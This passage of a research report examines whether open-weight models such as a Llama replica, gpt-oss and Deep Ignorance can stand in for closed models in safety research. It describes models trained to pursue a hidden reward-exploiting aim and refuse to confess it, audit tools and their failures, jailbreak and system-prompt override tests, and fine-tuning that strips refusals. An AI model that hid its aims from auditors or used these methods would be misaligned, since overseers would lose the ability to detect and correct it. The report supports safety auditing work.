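The public autoencoder did contain a promising feature. It was active when the Llama model read the synthetic documents and when it showed three habits from the list: adding needless decimal places, recommending films and urging people to vote. But the team did not run an auditing game, and they say they do not know whether the feature would have led investigators to the hidden aim.

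### Why the Llama model kept its secret

The two questioning techniques in the table work by taking the model out of its usual role. In one, the model writes the user's next message. In the other, it continues an ordinary text, such as a sentence that begins to explain the root cause of "the assistant's" strange behaviour. A model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

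Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues ran each technique 100 times on the Llama model. If the true confession rate were still 1.2 per cent, 100 attempts would produce no confession about 30 per cent of the time (0.988¹⁰⁰), so the first difference could be luck. The second is very unlikely to be luck, because at a true rate of 11.4 per cent, the chance of 100 failures in a row is about six in a million.

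The adversarial training is the best-supported explanation. Both techniques worked on the Llama model before that stage and failed after it, with the base model and everything else unchanged. The Llama team also generated interrogations in which the model resisted a trick that had worked on Claude, and trained on them. Anthropic's auditors had started Claude's answer for it, as if in a hidden scratchpad, which sometimes got Claude to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

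The change from reinforcement learning to DPO may also have contributed. When the team trained Llama on high-scoring answers without the low-scoring ones for contrast, the model learned the 46 flaws used in training but became less likely to exploit the five left out. The training method can therefore change what a model learns from much the same data. But nobody has tried reinforcement learning on the Llama version, so its effect on the secrecy is unknown.

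There is less evidence that the base model caused the difference. Llama's weak result on newly described flaws suggests that it learned a narrower aim than Claude did, perhaps because of the base model or DPO. But a narrower aim would not explain why Llama stopped confessing, since it confessed readily before its adversarial training.

Anyone with the right infrastructure could test how reinforcement learning affects Llama, but only Anthropic can apply the Llama recipe to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

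The repeat is good evidence that the general method works on another company's model, with training on documents and answers planting an aim that extends to new cases and further training hiding it. But it doesn't reliably show how often a given technique would expose the original model's aim. A researcher who had only the Llama model would have dismissed the text-continuation technique, which worked on Claude about one time in nine.

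### What outsiders did with the Llama model

Other researchers have used the copy for experiments that need weights. Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, trained an adapter that stays off while the model answers a question and then switches on to review the answer honestly. Half the answers in their test exploited a flaw, and the adapter judged 96 per cent of all the answers correctly. Without the adapter, the model never admitted to exploiting a flaw, which amounts to 50 per cent accuracy. Ordinary Llama, reading the same answers with no knowledge of the flaws, scored 72 per cent, so that is the fairer baseline.

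The paper also shows how easily a substitute can be mistaken for the original. Its account of earlier research describes Anthropic's own model as a version of Llama, although its results section credits the repeated experiment. A reader could conclude that the 96 per cent was measured on Anthropic's original model.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) tested a related idea, an adapter that trains a model to report what it has learned. With the adapter, the Llama model reported 16 of its 52 habits but never the aim behind them, which would have counted as a loss under the rules of the original game.

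### AuditBench

Testing on a single planted aim is narrow, since a tool might happen to suit that one model. In February 2026 some of the same researchers released 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). These include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

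The researchers made four versions of the model for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. To plant it, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on 40,000 documents that describe it. To hide it, they either trained the model only on answers that don't reveal the behaviour or used KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

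An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. Across the tool sets, it identified the behaviour in an average of 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training not to confess. The average fell to 22.2 per cent on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and been trained with KTO not to confess. Both types had the same base model and the same 14 behaviours, so the difference in training alone more than halved the success rate.

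Access to the weights helped less than one might expect. The best tool had a second model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, and raised the agent's success rate from 35.5 to 58 per cent. The tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on the easiest models, but on average they made the agent slightly worse on all the models with KTO. The agent sometimes followed false leads from noisy results. An API may still not be enough, because many commercial chat services do not let customers make a model continue plain text.

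AuditBench also helps to explain the silent Llama model. With the best tool, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 82.6 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents and been trained with KTO. Those models are also versions of Llama 3.3 70B, so text continuation can work on Llama models. The tests differ in other ways, for example because the agent could succeed without a confession, but the comparison again suggests that the silence comes from the details of the training rather than the base model.

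The project's Hugging Face page, auditing-agents, lists 154 models and 53 datasets, including the preference data for the Llama repeat. Other groups have begun to use them. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) took seven AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, that clearly showed their planted behaviour. They fine-tuned a small part of each model on examples of a similar behaviour. The models learned it faster than ordinary Qwen did, which revealed that they already had a tendency towards it. The method does not always need a second model for comparison. In other tests, they trained one model on several behaviours, and it usually learned the behaviour it already had more readily than the others.

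Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues caution that all their models have narrow, deliberate flaws, which may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually in ordinary training. A tool that works on AuditBench might therefore still fail on Claude, though one that fails on AuditBench is probably not ready for Claude.

### Whether a result survives a change of base model

The most direct evidence comes from much smaller models. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two open models with about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed a given quirk about equally often. They then measured how well four tools could detect the quirks from the models' activations.

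The training methods that made the Italian-food quirk easy to detect on OLMo mostly did so on Gemma too, but for a set of false beliefs about baking cakes, the ranking of methods by ease of detection changed substantially. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the change. Szablewski and colleagues advise researchers to test a tool on several base models before assuming it works in general. Their models may be too small to show how far this applies to a model like Claude.

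The tools also worked best when they could compare a model with its version before the quirk was planted. Outsiders can make this comparison in the Llama repeat because ordinary Llama is public. For a closed model, they would need the developer to share both versions.

Training methods also affect how realistic a test model is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that the general chat quality of 80 published models trained on example answers had fallen to 86 per cent of the base model's. Retraining them with DPO recovered much of the loss. One common tool also became better at finding the planted rule in models that recovered more of their general ability, so a damaged substitute model can make a tool look worse than it is.

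A team at Meta has tried to measure how well open models can stand in for closed ones. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven models the same yes-or-no questions about short passages. They recorded each model's confidence as log-odds:

*log-odds = log(probability of yes) − log(probability of no)*

They then deleted one sentence at a time and measured how much the log-odds changed. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 80 per cent, its log-odds are about 1.39. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability to 50 per cent, the log-odds fall to 0, so that sentence contributed 1.39 to the answer.

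For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, the open model's log-odds accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the closed model's. For the effects of deleting sentences, the figure was only 40 per cent. Two models can thus agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text. The gap is partly an artefact, because models that get most questions right will agree on most answers, and it shrank when the researchers allowed for this. Even so, 40 per cent is low for anyone hoping to explain a closed model by studying an open one.

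The closed models in this comparison came from OpenAI and Google, whose APIs gave the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and GPT-5 because neither gives users these probabilities. Outsiders therefore cannot use this method to find out how well Llama stands in for Claude.

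## gpt-oss: a separate model that OpenAI built for release

A substitute should resemble a closed model more closely if the same company makes both. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open language models since GPT-2. They share with OpenAI's closed models data filters, training methods and most of a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens). OpenAI documented the preparation in unusual detail, so the release gives a good idea of what it takes to produce a separate model and how much researchers can learn from one about the models a company sells.

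### Two delays before launch

The plan became public around 1 April 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted an announcement by Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Lightcap said startups and developers wanted models they could fine-tune and run on their own premises. gpt-oss was therefore mainly a product for developers, although OpenAI also hoped it would help safety researchers.

OpenAI meant to release the model in June. Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for 'Something Amazing'* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, postponed it because of "something unexpected and quite amazing". In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, explaining why the standard for release was high: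 "This one can't be deprecated" (withdrawn from service). The second delay lasted about three weeks, and OpenAI released the models on 5 August.

### What OpenAI had to prepare

The table is based on OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). The last column is an estimate of whether OpenAI would have needed to do the same work to release o4-mini, a closed reasoning model it was already selling.

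| Work | What OpenAI did for gpt-oss | Needed to release o4-mini? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Trained two new models | No |
| Data filtering | Reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material | No, because its training was finished |
| Chat format | Published the format and software for producing it | Yes |
| Compression | Trained the models to work with about 4 bits per weight | Optional, but useful to outsiders |
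| Software for running the model | Wrote reference code and worked with hosting companies | Yes |
| Safety tests | Fine-tuned the model for harmful uses and had outsiders review the method | Yes |

Much of the work would thus have been necessary for any release. The new training runs were the price of keeping o4-mini private.

Both models are mixtures of experts. The larger one has 116.8 billion weights in 36 layers, with 128 experts in each layer. For every token, a small table of weights called a router scores the experts, and the model uses the four with the highest scores. It mixes their outputs in these proportions:

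*share of an expert = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) for the four chosen experts*

If the four scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the experts contribute 53, 20, 20 and 7 per cent of the result. In all, the model uses only 5.1 billion weights for each token.

*OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that OpenAI used only publicly known components, so that the release would not expose the design of its best models. OpenAI's model card describes the router and gives the number of active experts as 4 out of 128, though the article incorrectly reports that the card leaves out the routing mechanism and gives the number as 12 out of 64. The card also states the model's width, 2,880, the kind of figure OpenAI had asked Carlini and colleagues to withhold for GPT-3.5-turbo.

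OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss with its "most advanced pre-training and post-training techniques", and that the later stages of training were similar to o4-mini's. It could release the model without revealing these techniques, because a checkpoint does not contain the training recipe.

The compression made the larger model much easier to run. OpenAI stored the experts' weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits for each weight and an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight on average. Nearly all of the model's weights are in the experts, and they take up:

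*114.7 billion × 4.25 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 61 billion bytes*

The remaining weights bring the total to about 65 gigabytes, which fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the more usual 16 bits per weight, the model would take 234 gigabytes and need at least three of these processors. Meta-SecAlign-70B, which has fewer weights, needs four. OpenAI applied the compression during post-training, so its published safety scores apply to the compressed model that people download. If a company compressed its model after testing, it would release a slightly different checkpoint from the one it tested.

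OpenAI also had to publish its chat format, called harmony. Users of a hosted model type a message, and the company's software adds markers that show who wrote each part. People who run gpt-oss themselves have to add these markers. Harmony ranks instructions by source, from highest to lowest: the system message, the developer, the user, the model and tools. It also separates the model's reasoning from the answer meant for the user. OpenAI warns that the model works properly only with the right format, so a researcher who gets the markers wrong might blame the model for a failure that the test software caused.

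### What the release cost

OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100-hours, or hours of use of a single H100, a widely used Nvidia processor. Training the smaller model took a little over 210,000.

OpenAI gives no price in dollars. The table uses two assumed prices for renting an H100, to give a rough range.

| Model | H100-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
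| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | $6.3 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | Just over 210,000 | Just over $0.4 million | Just over $0.6 million |

The number of hours comes from the model card's account of pretraining, so it may not include the later reinforcement learning, which OpenAI describes as "high-compute". The figures exclude salaries, failed runs, data collection, safety testing, and the cost of o3 and the other large models that OpenAI learned from.

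Goldman reports that Altman called gpt-oss "the result of billions of dollars of research". Even if so, OpenAI would have spent most of that money on its commercial models anyway. The relevant cost is what OpenAI spent only because it wanted an open model. IBM's figures for Granite allow a very rough estimate, since Granite's final pretraining run was a fifth of its total cost. At the same ratio, gpt-oss-120b would have cost $21 million to $32 million. The actual cost could easily have been lower, because OpenAI already had suitable data and filters, or higher, because its staff are expensive and the safety tests were elaborate.

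Even the higher figure is small for a company whose leading systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Cost therefore does not explain well why the largest developers do not prepare separate models, though they might find it hard to spare the staff and processors. Cost is a much more serious barrier for universities and small companies.

### The worst-case fine-tuning study

Before releasing an open-weight model, most developers test whether it refuses dangerous requests, but they learn little from this about how it will behave after someone retrains it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity before deciding whether to publish the weights.

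OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks and web browsing, and another on hacking contests in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text.

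OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dealing with dangerous abilities. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time, below that level. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese companies.

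| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge that is hard to look up | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
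| Professional-level hacking contests | 3 points lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on a simulated network, without hints | Both 0% | Not compared |

The biology training worked better than the cybersecurity training. Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and improving the model's use of a web browser. Neither helped much with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tasks and the retrained model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts. The retrained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75 per cent of the problems in the professional contests.

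OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both fields and did not greatly increase what open-weight models could already do. The comparison behind the second conclusion was cautious because the team retrained only gpt-oss, which probably made it look more dangerous relative to the other models than it was.

The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better with more data, better tools or further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The outside results are also slightly less reassuring than OpenAI's own. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four tests with OpenAI, and on average the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3.

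The study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but not in o4-mini's. After the team trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict, so halving the data seems to have made little difference. The comparison did not isolate the effect of the filters reused from GPT-4o, and the two models differed in other ways, so it does not show that those filters were useless.

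#### Why outsiders can check this study only in part

Wallace and colleagues did not release the fine-tuned models or their full training recipe. They had good reason, because they built those models to help with dangerous tasks. But outsiders therefore cannot get the checkpoints that support OpenAI's claim about its open model. The team also started from a near-final checkpoint rather than the released one, and says its numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card.

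Outsiders can still test OpenAI's conclusion by fine-tuning the released gpt-oss, and they would disprove it if they reached the High level. A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence, because OpenAI has better reinforcement-learning software and private data. Outsiders can't run even this limited test on o3, because OpenAI has not released its weights.

OpenAI showed unpublished details of its data and method to three reviewers: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, which evaluates AI models. They also read a draft and questioned the researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they marked as most urgent. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but it declined to use a stronger method of choosing among attempts in every test. The card lists the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected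 and gives its reasons.

### What gpt-oss shows about OpenAI's production models

OpenAI said at launch that gpt-oss performed "comparably to our frontier models on internal safety benchmarks". The model card supports this claim for jailbreaks but not for instruction priority, which is whether a model obeys the system message when a user tries to override it. The table gives the percentage of tests that each model passed.

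| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks: non-violent crime | 97.9% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Jailbreaks: violence | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Jailbreaks: abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.3% | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Jailbreaks: sexual content | 98.9% | 97.0% | 97.4% |
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Resisting a user who tries to override the system message | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |
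| Protecting a password in the system message | 96.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% |
| Protecting a password in the developer's message | 100% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

The gap between the two models was especially large on tests of keeping the system message secret, where gpt-oss-120b failed 16.8 per cent of the time and o4-mini failed 0.7 per cent. Someone who used gpt-oss-120b to estimate o4-mini's failure rate on these tests would have greatly overestimated it.

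Other tests would have misled an outsider in the opposite direction. On a harder set of conversations modelled on real use, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe replies about threatening harassment 83.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for o4-mini. So an outsider could not correct for the difference by assuming the open model always did worse.

OpenAI trained the models in similar ways, which makes these gaps surprising. The company says more research is needed to explain the results on instruction priority. If OpenAI could not explain why one model did worse, even with both sets of weights and full training records, outsiders have little basis for applying a result from gpt-oss to a closed model.

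The similar jailbreak scores are not strong evidence either. They come from known attacks, and all three models passed nearly all the tests, which left little room for a difference to appear. Meta-SecAlign also did well against fixed attacks, but failed almost half the time when the attacker used its weights. Researchers can run that kind of attack on gpt-oss but not on o4-mini. They could then try any successful attack on a closed OpenAI model. If it worked, they would have found a real weakness in that model, but if it failed, the model might still be vulnerable to a similar attack designed for its own weights.

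OpenAI's API and products also have safeguards outside the model, and OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss that they may need to add their own to match. A harmful answer from gpt-oss on a researcher's computer therefore does not show whether ChatGPT would give the same answer. Outsiders also cannot use gpt-oss to measure the effect of OpenAI's safety training, because the company released only the finished models, not the checkpoints from before that training.

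gpt-oss is more useful for studying reasoning. OpenAI hides the full reasoning, or chain of thought, of its commercial models, but anyone can read it in gpt-oss. OpenAI did not train the chain of thought directly to look acceptable, because a model trained that way might learn to hide bad intentions. Researchers can therefore test whether reading the chain of thought helps them catch misbehaviour. OpenAI says that it has followed the same principle since its first reasoning model, which makes the results more relevant to its closed models, but outsiders cannot check how closely the hidden reasoning resembles what they see in gpt-oss.

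### What the tokenizer and weights revealed

OpenAI describes the training data for gpt-oss only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, a 2025 analysis, used the released weights to learn a little more, including about GPT-5.

OpenAI's models since GPT-4o, including GPT-5, have used nearly the same tokenizer. Its vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens includes odd entries, such as whole phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. These entries do not prove that a model trained on the phrases, because a developer can build the tokenizer from different text than the model's training data.

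The weights provided a way to choose which tokens to investigate. Each token has a row of numbers in the model's embedding table, which turns tokens into the activations that enter the first layer. The analysis calculated the length of each row:

*length = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)*

A row containing only 3 and 4 would have a length of 5. Training often shrinks the rows of tokens that never appear in the data, so a short row can be a sign of an unused token. But many of the strange Chinese tokens had some of the longest rows, and the analysis did not fully explain why.

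It then asked GPT-5, two smaller versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to translate about 50 of these tokens, four times each. A model receives a token as a single number, so it has almost no way to work out the meaning of a token that never appeared in its training data. GPT-5 translated 18 of the tokens correctly all four times and failed every time on 19 others. Claude, which has a different tokenizer, translated them all, so the phrases themselves were not too difficult.

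This is good evidence that GPT-5's training data contained at least some of the phrases, but it does not show where OpenAI got them. Models were more likely to recognise phrases that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub (the correlation was 0.448), so the text might have come from there. But phrases common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too.

A reader on LessWrong objected that many factors affect the length of an embedding row, so researchers should run controlled experiments before drawing conclusions from it. This objection is a serious problem for the analysis's more speculative ideas, such as estimating the number of training steps from the short rows, but it matters less for the translation test, which used the lengths only to choose the tokens.

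The leak was minor, exposing some advertising phrases but no private records or long passages from books. But the odd tokens can also make a production model malfunction. GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word for "people" when asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". An attacker could use the open weights to look for other inputs that make the closed model malfunction.

OpenAI could have prevented this by giving gpt-oss a new tokenizer, but that would have made it less like OpenAI's other models. A developer faces the same choice with every component of a substitute model. Each component that the open model shares with the closed one helps both researchers and attackers learn more about the closed model.

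### No general successor by December 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have released a newer general-purpose open-weight model by early December 2026. Its research page lists releases from July to early November, including several versions of GPT-6, but no such model. Amazon (2026) introduced its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December and compared it with open-weight models from several companies, but not OpenAI. In August, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b to test the company's new chip.

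OpenAI has released more specialised models. Windows Report's *OpenAI Launches Privacy Filter* describes a small one that finds personal details in text so that people can remove them. A more relevant example is gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model reads a developer's safety policy and judges whether messages comply with it. It is a safety classifier with public weights, and Anthropic has not released one for Claude. OpenAI could publish it without exposing a closed model because OpenAI had built the classifier on gpt-oss, which anyone could already download.

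OpenAI's closed models have become much more dangerous if misused. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above High. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that even a determined attacker could not bring it up to High. If OpenAI applies the same standard to its next open model, that model will have to be far worse at hacking than Astra, so it will be a poor substitute for Astra in tests of whether Astra's safeguards work.

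## Deep Ignorance: research models trained from scratch on public data

Outsiders can attack gpt-oss but cannot tell what any one safety measure contributed to it. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the Pythia models, and the UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem by building a set of models to publish. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a model is harder to misuse if it is never trained on text about dangerous biology.

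Most of the usual barriers to release did not apply to these models, which left only cost. The models have 6.9 billion weights each and copy Pythia's published design. No other developer's licence covers the weights. The training text came from public datasets, so people who extract text from the models will find only what those datasets already contain. Web pages remain under copyright, however, so the Munich court's reasoning about stored lyrics could in principle apply to these models.

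### The two-stage filter

Deep Ignorance trained each model on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion were split evenly between web pages and more specialised material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia and practice questions. The researchers trained one model on all of this text. For the others, they removed documents on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

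The web collection alone has about 410 million documents, and having a language model read them all would take a lot of computing, so the filter begins with a word search. O'Brien and colleagues built the list of 6,178 search terms by having Llama 3.3 70B pick out technical terms from 15,231 biology papers. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data, as about 92 per cent of the web documents did.

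A small language model, fine-tuned to tell dual-use biology from other text, then checks the documents that the word search flagged. It removes any document that it estimates has more than about a 1 per cent chance of containing dual-use content.

The researchers also tried a stronger filter that skips this second reading and removes every flagged document. It removed 8.4 per cent of the web documents and 9.4 per cent of those in the last stage. In a test on labelled documents, the word search caught 98 per cent of those on dual-use biology, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were on the subject. The stronger filter therefore discards a lot of harmless science.

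The training data for the filtered models repeated a little of the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens, and every other training setting was the same. A difference between two of these models is therefore good evidence of the filter's effect.

### What filtering achieved

The researchers measured biology knowledge with part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of facts related to hazardous subjects. A model can score 46 per cent without knowing any biology, by always choosing the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly when given only the answer choices. They also made a harder version in which the model assigns a probability to each of the four answers without being shown the others, and the most probable answer counts as its choice.

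| Model | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strong filter, then two-stage filter for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Unfiltered, with later safety training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Strong filter, with later safety training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |
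| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | Varies by test |

The strongly filtered model did no better than guessing on the harder version, and its general ability hardly changed. But the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above guessing on that version, so the filter had little knowledge to remove, while a leading model would know far more.

The later safety training in the table combines circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes text on the forbidden subject. Latent adversarial training strengthens this by disturbing the activations during training to bring out bad answers. These methods lowered the multiple-choice biology score more than filtering did.

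Filtering did better when the researchers attacked the weights. They fine-tuned the models on two passes through 24,453 biology papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the earlier post-training methods did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores.

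This is still a small amount of training, about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain than the computing. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect than this fairly harmless stand-in.

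The filter gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers asked the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the abstract with each question. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented correct answers in this test, so the two defences complement each other. However, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with a prompt that contained the information. How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who can find and understand the right paper may not need the model, but an assistant that searches the web can find papers for people who could not find them themselves.

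Filtering also seems to suit some safety aims better than others. O'Brien and colleagues found that another project's models, trained on data with toxic text removed, did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

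### What the researchers released

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page lists 18 models. The researchers saved money by building later models from earlier ones. Four come from the long first stage of training, eight continue from there through the last 50 billion tokens, and six add circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. Most also come with intermediate checkpoints (101 for the first stage and 11 for the last), so others can study when a model learns a subject.

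The code is public too, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection includes the unfiltered training data and the test questions. The researchers withheld only the documents that the filter removed. This is a modest precaution, because anyone could recover many of them by applying a similar filter to the public data.

Other groups have used the models to test the project's main claim, as EleutherAI had invited them to. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested ten published defences, including Deep Ignorance, and found that none could prevent retraining from restoring the removed knowledge. It left out two other methods because their developers had released no models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) used the filtered and unfiltered checkpoints to argue that the gap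 in resistance between them does not show that missing knowledge protects the filtered model.

That dispute is not settled, but both sides are working on the same files. When a company reports that it filtered a closed model's training data, outsiders lack the files they would need for such a dispute. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

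Some of the same researchers, including Kyle O'Brien, have since used this approach to study how text about AI affects models' behaviour. For *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), the team trained models of the same size on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent, and some of the effect survived later training. The team also released its models and data.

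### What the project cost

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is:

*operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens*

For each token, a weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. For one Deep Ignorance model:

*6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²²*

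The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. O'Brien and colleagues report a total of 3.14 × 10²² operations, about 1/320 of that threshold. Their total includes some calculations that their software repeated to save memory.

They also measured how fast their chips worked, which gives the training time:

*3.14 × 10²² operations ÷ 5.58 × 10¹⁴ per second ≈ 56 million seconds ≈ 15,600 H100-hours*

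This is about five days on the project's 128 H100s. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 H100-hours. The table uses the same assumed rental prices as the gpt-oss estimate.

| Work | H100-hours | At $2 an hour | At $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 15,632 | $31,000 | $47,000 |
| Filtering the data once | 2,880 | $5,800 | $8,600 |

O'Brien and colleagues say filtering adds less than 1 per cent to the cost of training, which is correct for the number of operations. But filtering used 18 per cent as much chip time as training one model, so the chips were evidently idle for much of it. A developer who budgeted 1 per cent could pay much more than planned, although better software would probably reduce the bill, and several models can share the same filtered data.

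The project cost much more than one training run. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining, and at these prices it would pay for 10 to 15 complete runs. The published models used the equivalent of between four and five runs. The difference may reflect a higher price per hour or unpublished trial runs. The contract also excludes salaries and the computing for the attacks. Even so, a well-funded university department could afford a project like this.

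Filtering is expensive to check because it happens before pretraining. A developer that uses unlearning to remove a subject from a model already has the earlier checkpoint, so it can compare the two at almost no extra cost. A developer that filters has no such checkpoint and has to train a second model on the unfiltered data. For Deep Ignorance, this added less than $50,000. At the scale of gpt-oss-120b, the two models together would cost roughly $8 million to $13 million. A company is unlikely to train its leading model twice just for a comparison, so outsiders who want to see such a pair for a filtered frontier model will probably find that none exists.

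### Whether the result holds for larger models

O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50 per cent on the original WMDP biology test, and used the rest of their budget to compare filters rather than try to match the best models of the same size. They also skipped instruction training. The models often repeat themselves and do not follow instructions, so researchers cannot use them as they are to study refusals or jailbreaks.

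Several studies from 2026 examine how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous text, because models this small have no dangerous abilities to measure. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model using about a thirtieth of the computing when they had removed whole documents, and less than a seven-thousandth when they had removed individual medical tokens. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

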